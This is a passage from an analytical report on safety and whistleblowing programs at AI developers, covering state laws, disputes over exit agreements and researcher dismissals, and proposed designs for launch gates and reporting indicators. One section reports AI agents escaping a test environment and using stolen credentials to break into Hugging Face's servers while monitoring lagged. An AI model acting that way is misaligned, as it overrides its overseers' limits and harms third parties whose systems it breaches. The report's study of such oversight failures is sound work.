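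The list combines values-based and compliance-based measures. A company can satisfy the sixth sign with an annual email, and the seventh is an ordinary prohibition. The second and third are close to what Paine meant by integrity, because they concern how people make decisions and what they are rewarded for. The fourth and fifth are the most unusual because they require evidence that the program works, a subject on which all nine companies in the institute's index received zero.

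The Code lists these signs as examples, so a signatory does not have to show all of them. A company could point to its annual reminder and a speech by its chief executive and postpone the survey to another year.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the most detailed requirements for reporting channels. Large developers must give certain employees a reasonable internal process for anonymously reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The company must send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and its response. Every quarter, it must also share the reports with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. It may not retaliate or use contracts to stop these employees from reporting such dangers to the authorities.

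Someone who hears back every month knows that the reporting channel is working. But the law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who learns by chance that the safety team reused an old result may not be covered, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, focuses on published frameworks and on reports of safety incidents, which are due within 72 hours. It leaves whistleblower protection largely to the state's general labor law, which, like its counterpart in Illinois, protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The new Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster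 (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The other two laws have no such requirement. An auditor can look for signs of trouble that nobody has reported, such as a test report with the same numbers as the previous one.

California also made frameworks partly enforceable. A developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The rule gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also a reason to make fewer of them. For example, a company can avoid the risk of a violation by saying it "may consider" halting development instead of committing to halt at a precise threshold. Anthropic addresses the state's requirements in a separate compliance framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. This division makes legal sense,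 but employees may conclude that only one of the two documents matters.

### Whether a law can require values

A law can require some of the conditions in which employees act on a company's values, though it cannot make them share those values. These conditions include protection from retaliation, independence for the staff who assess risk, and a reply to everyone who reports a concern. They are worth having even in a company whose leaders care little about safety, because they help the employees who do care.

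Earlier attempts give little encouragement to go further. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's requirement to promote an ethical culture gave companies one more thing to demonstrate, possibly only on paper, and U.S. nuclear regulators chose not to make their safety-culture traits binding.

Measure 8.3 takes a middle position by naming signs that a regulator could check. Surveys and records of how a company handled reports are harder to fake than a code of conduct, but a company that expects to show its survey to regulators has a reason to ask easy questions. Staff may answer more cautiously if they think a bad result could bring a fine. The measure would be more useful if someone outside the company wrote the questions and received the answers directly from employees. Short and Toffel's findings on outside surveillance support this.

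### What documents cannot show

xAI shows how far a document and a company's record can differ. Stelling and colleagues gave its 2025 framework 50 percent for risk culture and 75 percent for encouraging staff to speak up, among the highest scores in each category. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F for governance and accountability in 2026 and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The dates and criteria differ, so the results do not strictly contradict each other, but someone who had read only the framework would probably have expected better.

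Companies may also do things that they do not publish, and their internal practice may become stricter while their framework becomes vaguer. Stelling and colleagues name both possibilities as limits of their method.

Outsiders can also seldom tell from the documents whether a company kept its promises. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Outsiders know about these lapses only because Anthropic reported them. If a developer has reported none, it may have met every deadline or may not have checked.

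Anthropic now pays for an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers only procedures and excludes "substantive outcomes". Such a review can establish that a team filed its test report and that the right executives approved it, but not whether the test was any good, whether evaluators felt able to raise doubts, or how managers responded when they did.

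## Cases from AI developers

Outsiders mostly learn how managers respond to employees' doubts when a dispute becomes public. Several disputes at AI developers have become public since 2024, and they give some idea of how reporting channels, confidentiality rules and exit contracts work in practice. In most of them, the company and the employee disagree about what happened.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

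In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had made departing employees promise not to criticize the company if they wanted to keep their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The Information, a technology news site, reports that whistleblowers also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to investigate.

The clause was a rule with a penalty, and Becker's model explains why it could be very effective. Public criticism is certain to be noticed, and for some staff the equity at stake was worth more than anything else they owned. A departing researcher could not use OpenAI's stated mission, to make sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, as a legal defense.

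Chief executive Sam Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the clause and released most former staff from it. If Altman did not know, nobody who knew had told him or been able to change it, which is also a failure of internal reporting.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked developers to give up agreements that bar criticism about risk and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization. They also asked developers to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI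 withheld their names.

A second dispute followed in July 2024, when insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent such disclosures. According to *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October. Transformer criticized that version for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. OpenAI has since updated the policy.

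OpenAI's values did not stop it from using these contracts. It changed the contracts after press reports. The complaint to the SEC could cite a specific rule, because US securities regulations forbid companies to impede reports to the agency. An employee who could only argue that the contracts were contrary to the mission would have had a weaker case.

### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta enforced a similar contract. In 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published *Careless People*, a critical memoir about the company. Meta's staff denounced the book on social media. Meta then took her to arbitration, a private alternative to court, under the agreement she had signed on leaving, and obtained an order barring her from promoting the book.

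Meta called the book outdated and its accusations against executives false. Wynn-Williams maintained her account and testified to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. The order did not prevent that testimony, but it limited what she could say in public. Transformer describes a London stage appearance late that year at which she sealed her lips and gestured to her host to answer whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

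Her complaints mostly concerned Facebook's business rather than AI. An arbitrator who enforces a contract also does not decide whether the criticism is true. The case matters to Meta's AI staff because it shows that the company will use such an agreement. An AI researcher who has signed one can reasonably expect the same treatment, regardless of Meta's general commitment to responsible releases.

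### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were looking for information they needed for a task. The months before the breach also involved decisions by managers.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a letter that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent to Altman on October 29. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that slowing the tests would put release dates at risk. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had omitted these warnings from its August 31 reply to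 an earlier letter.

If this account is right, internal reporting worked up to the point of decision, since employees raised their concerns and the people with power to act heard them. But no rule seems to have required executives to fix the monitoring, or record why they would not, before testing continued. Engineers' warnings before the Challenger launch had failed in the same way.

OpenAI later built new monitors and found that, in a replay of the incident, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. This supports the two employees' view that better monitoring was possible, although a replay is an easier test than a live incident because the engineers already know what to look for. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

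OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team that summer, according to *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The team had monitored catastrophic risks, and its duties went to other groups. Spreading the work could bring it closer to the engineers who build the models, but it could also leave nobody clearly responsible for responding to the next warning.

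### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had worked on the same investigation and on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' reasoning readable enough for people to monitor. Wang was a program manager.

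OpenAI enforced its rules on sensitive information through an internal investigation and dismissal. It had also made promises that favored outside scrutiny. On September 12, Altman had called it "a great idea" to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Late that month, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which companies agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

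OpenAI described the firings as a response to a "breach of trust". In a public statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations.

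OpenAI did not publish the details, but the press has reported some. The company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. It also mentions the earlier arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had reason to worry about its secrets.

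The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied leaking a story about a new model's design to The Information. The table gives the reason each researcher says the company offered, and the reply.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Reply |
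|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | Board members and senior executives knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
| Wang | Access to an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |

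Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak could have been doing his job and broken a rule in how he did it. OpenAI could have enforced a real rule because the researchers had become inconvenient. To judge this, an outsider would need to know the policy's wording at the time, the content of the messages, and how OpenAI treated other staff who used disappearing messages for reasons unrelated to safety.

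OpenAI's position has some merit. A developer has to protect its model designs, and disappearing messages prevent an investigator from checking what someone shared. But they also leave no evidence that anyone shared a secret. The company may have withheld the details to protect the researchers' privacy or the designs, and employers seldom publish the results of such investigations.

Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. The timing makes this a fair question, but the argument assumes that the researchers allegedly shared the kind of information OpenAI had promised to give evaluators, which is disputed. Koch also founded AIWI, the whistleblower nonprofit, so he is not a neutral observer.

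Who is right matters less for the effect on other staff, because they can see the penalty but not the offense. Korbak and colleagues wrote that former coworkers had become afraid to speak, and that everyone was "left guessing where the line is". Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents in Haifa had feared the unknown consequences of picking up their children late more than the small fine that replaced them. At OpenAI, the same uncertainty would discourage staff from having the conversations with evaluators that the company says it wants.

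It would also make the penalties uneven. An employee who tells METR too much can lose her job, while one who leaves out an awkward result will probably never be caught. If she is unsure what she may share, she has good reason to share less. Wang's account raises a similar problem. If promptly reporting an accident counted against her, colleagues will be slower to report their own. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed the reason she gives.

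How OpenAI carried out the dismissals also matters, because Tyler's research suggests that staff judge a decision partly by whether the people it affects got a hearing. Korbak says that the company gave him his reason only verbally and that a security guard walked him out. All three say that nobody asked them about a board-level memo they were rumored to have shared. OpenAI calls its investigation thorough, but employees who know only the public accounts cannot judge whether it was fair.

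The three asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety organizations. The House Democrats asked what the researchers had shared, why that was grounds for dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They set a deadline of November 13 and wanted OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

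### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Woo and Palazzolo in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner worked on an AI safety team, and Izmailov had spent time on it. Aschenbrenner later said in a podcast interview that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety, which he had shared with outside researchers for feedback after removing sensitive material. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz cautioned that this was only one side of the story and noted that OpenAI still had not responded after more than a week.

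In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, OpenAI's explanation was that she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

In each dispute the company cites a breach of conduct, while the employee or outside critics say the real reason was safety work. This pattern is a reason for suspicion, but it is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks. A company with many safety researchers who talk to outsiders will eventually dismiss some of them for real breaches of confidentiality, and people who disagree with their employer can also commit ordinary misconduct. Evidence that OpenAI had tolerated staff who leaked flattering news about its products would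 be much stronger.

### Lapses that developers reported themselves

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late. This is the clearest case of a developer reporting its own departure from its safety framework. The delay counted as a breach because the framework set a fixed deadline. If the framework had only asked staff to test "regularly", a three-day delay would not have been a breach. Anthropic also admitted a weakness in the tests in the same announcement, which a deadline alone could not have revealed.

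Anthropic responded to missing its own testing deadline by extending the interval between tests to six months. This may have been a sensible correction by people who had learned from the lapse, but it also made the deadline easier to meet, and no outsider had to approve the change.

Anthropic had little to lose from the admission, since it judged the risk minimal. Developers have been slower to volunteer bad news when more was at stake. Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face had announced it, and that OpenAI did not disclose at least one other incident for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Altman conceded, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

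Anthropic has also faced criticism on this point. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. Both replied, but Casar judged in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither had been as open as the members had asked. A company's record of admitting to late paperwork is therefore not a reliable guide to how it will handle a serious incident.

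### What staff told AIWI

AIWI interviewed current and former staff of leading developers and reported in mid-2025 that many did not know about, understand or trust internal reporting channels. One said they felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Some also suspected that a report would change nothing.

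AIWI did not say how many people it interviewed, how it found them, or which companies the quoted employees worked for. It published the quotations as part of a campaign for companies to release their whistleblowing policies, which every insider it spoke to supported. People who talk to an organization for whistleblowers are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the interviews cannot show how common distrust is.

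This objection applies less to the finding about ignorance of the official procedure. Someone worried enough to contact AIWI has more reason than most to look up the procedure, so if these people did not know it, their colleagues probably knew no more. AIWI also said its conversations had left it with an acceptable impression of at least one company.

The interviews took place before California's SB 53 came into force, before Anthropic published its policy, and before OpenAI updated its own. Some staff may know more now, but a published policy does little to reduce the fear of being quietly reassigned.

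At least one developer sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign, although Koch says his organization had offered help before and after the launch. He declined to name the company. Employees there would presumably hesitate to speak to AIWI, so the interviews may leave out people at the company where an outside view would be most useful.

### What public cases leave out

Public cases come mostly from concerns that companies failed to resolve, because a concern that managers handle well seldom becomes news. A journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers reports in Transformer that almost all of them had tried an official channel, without success, before they approached the press.

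Suppose staff at each of three developers have 20 serious safety concerns in a year. At the first, they raise all 20, managers resolve 19, and the employee who raised the unresolved one goes to a newspaper. At the second, staff are afraid and raise only two. Managers ignore both, and one of the employees who raised them goes to a newspaper. At the third, staff are too afraid to raise any. Outsiders see one scandal at each of the first two companies and none at the third, which has the worst program.

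For the same reason, the number of disputes at OpenAI is poor evidence that it treats dissent worse than its rivals do. Reporters watch the company closely, and its staff have been willing to take public positions. Korbak and two colleagues say that 394 employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and that open disagreement was normal there until OpenAI dismissed the three of them. People who are used to speaking freely may protest more loudly when they think the rules have changed. Google DeepMind hardly appears in these cases, which could mean that its channels work, that its staff are afraid, or that reporters have looked less.

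The people who supply the facts also have something at stake. Dismissed employees want to protect their reputations, companies have to think about lawsuits, and politicians and campaigners want new rules. Several important claims have reached the public through more than one of these sources. For example, the lawmakers took the claim about warnings before the Hugging Face breach from a newspaper.

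Employees can also leave without saying anything, and departures are easier to count. By August 2024, around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024). Jan Leike, who had helped lead its long-term safety research, said publicly that safety culture had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Others gave less explicit reasons, and people also leave safety teams for higher pay or to start companies, as OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever did when he founded a rival developer devoted to safe AI.

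## What the findings imply for a safety program at an AI developer

Published comparisons of AI developers grade their safety frameworks and policies, but none shows which programs prevent misconduct. A developer therefore has to rely on evidence from banks, factories, hospitals and laboratory games. How well that evidence applies depends on how AI developers differ from the settings that researchers studied.

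### Differences from other workplaces

Many employees joined for the mission. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's mission "has been central to our lives". This favors a values orientation, because staff who share a company's purpose need less pressure to follow rules that serve it, and in experiments, sanctions did the most damage where trust was high. Confidence in this conclusion can only be moderate, because nobody has published figures on how many recruits still come for the mission, and staff can also justify skipping a test by citing a mission to beat careless rivals.

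A few leaders make the decisive choices. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, leadership can reject safeguards its own advisory group recommends. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff with direct knowledge of the models fear executives will choose profits over safety. Her sources are anonymous, so their accounts do not establish how common this fear is. Still, the concentration of power is a reason to have rules that bind leaders, enforced by someone they cannot overrule. This is one of the safer conclusions because it rests on who holds authority, not on a survey. An ordinary compliance program would not be enough, because its officers usually answer to the same leaders.

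The harms are rare but severe, which favors strict controls where the company can identify the danger in advance. Suppose 300 people can copy a model's weights, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so improperly in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent. A values program that halved each person's chance would reduce this to about 14 percent. Limiting access to 20 people would reduce it to about 2 percent, even if each person's chance stayed the same.

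Risks also change faster than rules. Anthropic put four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect between February 24 and May 26, 2026, although some changes only clarified wording. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) and began preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face breach and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Staff will therefore meet some dangers before anyone writes a rule about them, which is a reason to rely on their judgment. It is less certain that a values-oriented program gives them that judgment, because the research measured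 honesty and willingness to report, not foresight.

Competitive pressure can defeat either kind of program. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) describe how schedule pressure at NASA reversed the burden of proof. Engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but by the time of the Challenger launch they had to show that it was unsafe. Rules fixed well before a launch help because they settle who has to prove what, but a company can rewrite its rules. OpenAI has said it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Rules therefore protect against competition mainly when changing them takes time or someone else's consent. This evidence is only suggestive, since Barkett and colleagues chose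 three well-documented disasters and acknowledge that these do not show how often a gradual loosening of safety standards ends in failure.

Finally, many employees own shares. In the earlier example, skipping a test was worth $5,000 to an engineer who would lose $100,000 if caught, so a 5 percent chance of detection was enough to deter her. If she also owns shares worth $2 million and expects a delayed launch to lower their price by 1 percent, skipping the test is worth $25,000, and the chance of detection needed to deter her rises to 25 percent. Colleagues who might report her also own shares. These incentives are a reason to have checks done by people whose pay does not depend on the launch, in line with the experiment in which finance professionals complied less when their pay depended on profit. Confidence in this conclusion is moderate, because shares also lose value after a disaster.

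### Rules and judgment for particular decisions

Fixed rules suit launch gates, the checks a model must pass before release, because software can enforce them. The main objections are that people may try to satisfy a gate's wording rather than its purpose, and that some thresholds are too vague for software to check. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research took assessments "more subjective than we would like". A gate can still specify what evidence is required and who must sign it, and leave people to interpret the evidence.

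The case for rules is even clearer for access to model weights. In 2024 Anthropic planned to grant only temporary access, after a written justification and another employee's approval, and to plant fake weights as bait for thieves. Such controls slow work down, which can lead a researcher to copy weights to an unapproved server, and the bait may look like distrust. Anthropic's plan included easy-to-use research tools that give no direct access to the weights, which removes much of the temptation to bypass the controls. Executives should follow the same access rules. *Encouraging Ethics in Organizations* describes a company that closed its separate executive dining rooms to support its stated value of mutual respect. Equal treatment on access would similarly show engineers that the rule is serious.

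Staff who deal with outside evaluators need a written rule on what they may always share, what they may never share and whom to ask about the rest. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear procedures like this. But a manager could share everything the rule always allows and still withhold a result that would change the evaluator's conclusion, so the rule should include a general duty to disclose any such result. The company will seldom catch a breach of that duty, so compliance depends largely on the manager's honesty. Evaluators would have a better chance of catching a breach if they could interview junior staff alone.

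Handling unforeseen risks takes values and judgment. Barkett and colleagues recommend that staff treat earlier safe releases as precedent, not proof, and that before each release they write out a plausible chain of decisions that could lead to failure. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check whether a company actively looks for hidden weaknesses, and not only whether it has policies. But judgment can drift. NASA's engineers openly recorded damage to the rocket seals for years, but each safe flight made the next approval easier. A simple rule can limit this drift by requiring someone to investigate every recorded anomaly and report the findings.

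Judgment is also needed when a weak test result technically passes. Kroll and colleagues cite research on organizations that sometimes stay safe with unreliable equipment by actively managing its known limits. Tests for dangerous abilities are similarly unreliable. People who want to launch can usually find a reason to accept a convenient result, so someone who gains nothing from the launch date should decide whether to accept it.

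Whether employees speak up depends mostly on their values, because a company rarely knows who noticed a problem and kept quiet. Icsi's *The essentials for a just and fair culture* (2026), a guide to industrial safety, notes that people often say "I knew it" after an accident, which means the information existed but never reached the managers. The argument against relying on conscience is that it leaves the bravest employees with all the risk. Speaking up may also achieve nothing. Top executives ignored two OpenAI employees who warned them about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). A safety program should therefore have rules that forbid retaliation and require managers to respond to concerns.

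### Two days before a launch

Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that answers at least half the questions correctly in a test of dangerous biological knowledge. A new model answers 30 percent correctly, and the team files its report. Two days before launch, an engineer objects that the testers asked each question only once. Testers often give a model several attempts and count the best answer, because a determined user would also try again. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its own tests had not done this. If each attempt independently has a 30 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one of three is right is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. A colleague replies that one attempt is the fairer measure, because a novice could not tell which of the three answers was correct. A new test would take five days, so the team cannot run it before the planned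 launch.

In a compliance-only program, the software approves the release because the report covers the right model, has a recent date and a signature, and gives a score below 50 percent. The engineer cannot fill in the hotline form's field for the broken rule, because the framework doesn't cover the number of attempts. An auditor who reads the file months later also finds nothing wrong. The same program would have caught a team that reused an old report. It would also have caught this flaw if someone had foreseen the problem and listed the required techniques in the framework.

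In a values-only program, the engineer probably speaks up sooner, and her manager takes the objection to the launch meeting. But no document defines a valid test, and nobody in the meeting has clear authority to stop the release. The launch lead sincerely points out that the last three models did no harm. The engineer now has to prove that the model is dangerous, which she can only do with the five-day test that nobody has run. Whether she wins the argument may depend on how careful or tired the team is. If nobody records her objection, the next team will not learn from it.

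A combined program has the same gate, but the report must describe how the testers ran the test, and any employee can object in writing to a required test. An objection keeps the gate closed until a reviewer outside the launch team answers in writing. The reviewer can order a new test, allow a release that blocks answers on biology, or reject the objection with reasons that go to the board. Barkett and colleagues propose giving objections similar standing, with a written answer and a way to bypass managers who are under pressure to ship.

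A program that lets staff object to a launch and trigger new tests can also fail. Engineers may stay silent, reviewers may approve everything, or staff may use objections to delay launches they dislike for other reasons. The tests also delay launches that turn out to be safe. If each test takes five days and one objection in twenty uncovers a dangerous ability, the company accepts an average of 100 days of delay for each discovery. That may be justified to prevent a biological attack but too long for a minor flaw. Leaders should decide which tests justify the delay before any particular launch is at stake.

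OpenAI has moved some way toward this design for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for a structured argument that a major reinforcement learning run is safe before the run continues. According to 卜's Chinese-language news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone else then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Each senior reviewer, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time, and performance reviews take safety into account.

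OpenAI's guidelines combine both orientations unusually well, because they require disagreement rather than just permit it. Their main weakness is that everyone with a veto is a senior employee of the company, so one deadline can influence all of them. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and it calls fully rigorous safety cases an "aspirational north star".

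### Who may grant exceptions

Some exceptions are sensible. In 2024 Anthropic's staff replaced placeholder tasks in a test of how independently a model could work, although on one reading the policy itself also had to be amended. Anthropic believed the new test was stronger. But staff who quietly improve on a rule get used to departing from it. Barkett and colleagues write that improvised fixes for small faults gradually became standard practice at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant before the 1979 accident.

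The person who grants an exception should not benefit from it. For a launch gate, this rules out the launch lead and arguably the chief executive. Each exception should have a written reason and an end date, both visible to staff. If a company grants the same exception three times, it should revise the rule or enforce it. Some rules, such as the ban on retaliation, should allow no exceptions.

Slow approvals tempt people to break rules, and an engineer who finds an attacker inside the network cannot wait for a committee. She should be free to take emergency steps that reduce risk, such as shutting down a server, and explain them afterward. Nobody should be able to use this exception to speed up a release.

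The largest exception is a decision to proceed despite serious risk, partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway. At Anthropic, this decision needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company can also use its Risk Reports to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high, even if it proceeds. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of these reports, and it must approve the reviewers. These checks offer better protection than executive approval alone, though a warning issued with a release does not make that release less risky.

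### Punishing breaches without deterring reports

The "just culture" approach used in transport and heavy industry is a workable starting point for an AI developer. *The European Railway Safety Culture Declaration* (European Union Agency for Railways, 2022) directs investigators to examine the system and working conditions instead of assigning blame, except in cases of gross negligence, willful violations and destructive acts.

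Under this standard, the testers who asked each question once would not be disciplined, because they made a defensible choice. A team that knowingly filed last month's result as new would be disciplined, as would a manager who punished the engineer for objecting. An employee who opens a confidential email by accident and reports it within minutes should be better off than one who hides it. A company with shared values still needs penalties, because it will struggle to convince staff that it means what it says if it tolerates flagrant breaches.

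The boundary is hard to draw because a choice that looked reasonable at the time can look grossly negligent after an accident, and managers may judge their critics more harshly than their friends. A panel that includes the employee's peers would help, as would short anonymous summaries of past cases that describe both the offense and the penalty. Without such summaries, people guess at the rule, as Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers now do.

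Reports of near misses should go to people who can fix the problem and have no disciplinary role. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends easy reporting of near misses in the use of AI systems, protected routes for escalation, and set routines for turning reports into better tests. A developer could apply these recommendations to its own staff. Protection should not cover deliberate acts, or someone could steal model weights and then avoid punishment by reporting the theft.

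### The order of introduction

The order that Kaptein (2015), in *The Effectiveness of Ethics Programs*, recommends, with a code first and a reporting line seventh, closely matches the one US companies already follow. Perhaps those companies found a sensible sequence, but the survey may also reflect common habits. An AI developer has reasons to choose differently:

1. Restrict access to model weights and block untested releases, because these controls work even if staff distrust the company.
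2. Write the rules for evaluators and exceptions with the engineers who will have to follow them.
3. Ban retaliation and name the people who must answer concerns, then open the reporting channel. A channel that nobody answers teaches staff not to use it.
4. Train managers and new employees on hard cases, including test results that technically pass.
5. Add routine audits and penalties for smaller breaches once staff know the rules.

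A developer should start changing pay and promotion as early as possible, because a bonus for launching on time can undermine every other step. Staff also need enough time to do the tests. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft template for developers, puts promoting a healthy risk culture under the same heading as defining responsibilities and allocating resources.

The strongest objection to this order is that penalties for smaller breaches come last, although accountability had the closest link with good conduct in Kaptein's survey. Serious deliberate breaches should therefore lead to discipline from the first day. Only penalties for matters such as late paperwork should wait, because imposing them early would mainly teach staff to hide problems. No experiment has tested this sequence, and a developer that already has audits should not suspend them to follow it,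 because conduct may worsen when sanctions disappear. It should look for the steps it lacks, which at most large developers are probably clearer rules for evaluators and a duty to answer concerns.

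## Indicators that tell the two kinds of program apart

To find out which steps it lacks, a developer has to measure something that differs between kinds of program. Companies often count policies, training sessions and reports because these are easy to count, but a strong program and one that exists only on paper can produce the same numbers.

### Why counts mislead

A written policy does little to tell the two kinds of program apart, because any company can write one. Mistral, a French developer that the Future of Life Institute graded F overall, says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel. The institute gave Meta ten points out of ten for training staff on its reporting system, and gave the other eight companies none. Yet Meta went to arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams, who faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaches her agreement.

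Training attendance can be a misleading indicator. AIWI's *AI Companies*, its campaign page on whistleblowing policies, cites a former insider who said that managers would automatically learn who had taken a course on internal whistleblowing. At such a company, low attendance could mean that staff are afraid to be seen taking the course, while high attendance could mean only that it is compulsory.

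Counts of reports have the same weakness as records of violations, because they combine how many breaches happen with how willing people are to report them:

reports = breaches × share of breaches that someone reports

The number of reports a company receives depends on both how much misconduct occurs and how much of it colleagues report. If staff at one developer commit 40 breaches in a year and colleagues report 10 percent of them, the company receives 4 reports. If staff at another commit 20 breaches and colleagues report half, it receives 10, more than twice as many reports from half the misconduct. Ten reports could also come from 100 breaches with a tenth reported, or from 10 breaches with all of them reported. Stubben and Welch found that more reports went with fewer lawsuits across many companies, but a company can't tell from that average which case it is in.

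The count also depends on what a company records. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports from 4,052 organizations that use NAVEX's systems. The median organization received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025. Organizations that tracked concerns from every route, including those outside the hotline and web form, had a much higher median than those that tracked only some. A company can therefore raise its count by asking managers to log conversations they already have.

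At the median rate, a developer with 4,000 employees would receive 66 reports a year. If 5 of them concerned safety testing and that number doubled, the total would rise to 71, and nobody looking at the total would notice the doubling.

### Eight indicators

Shares and comparisons are more useful than totals. The table lists eight, with the result expected under each kind of program. These predictions come from theories of deterrence, legitimacy and decoupling, and nobody has tested them at an AI developer.

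| Indicator | Definition and data source | Compliance-oriented | Values-oriented | Combined | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
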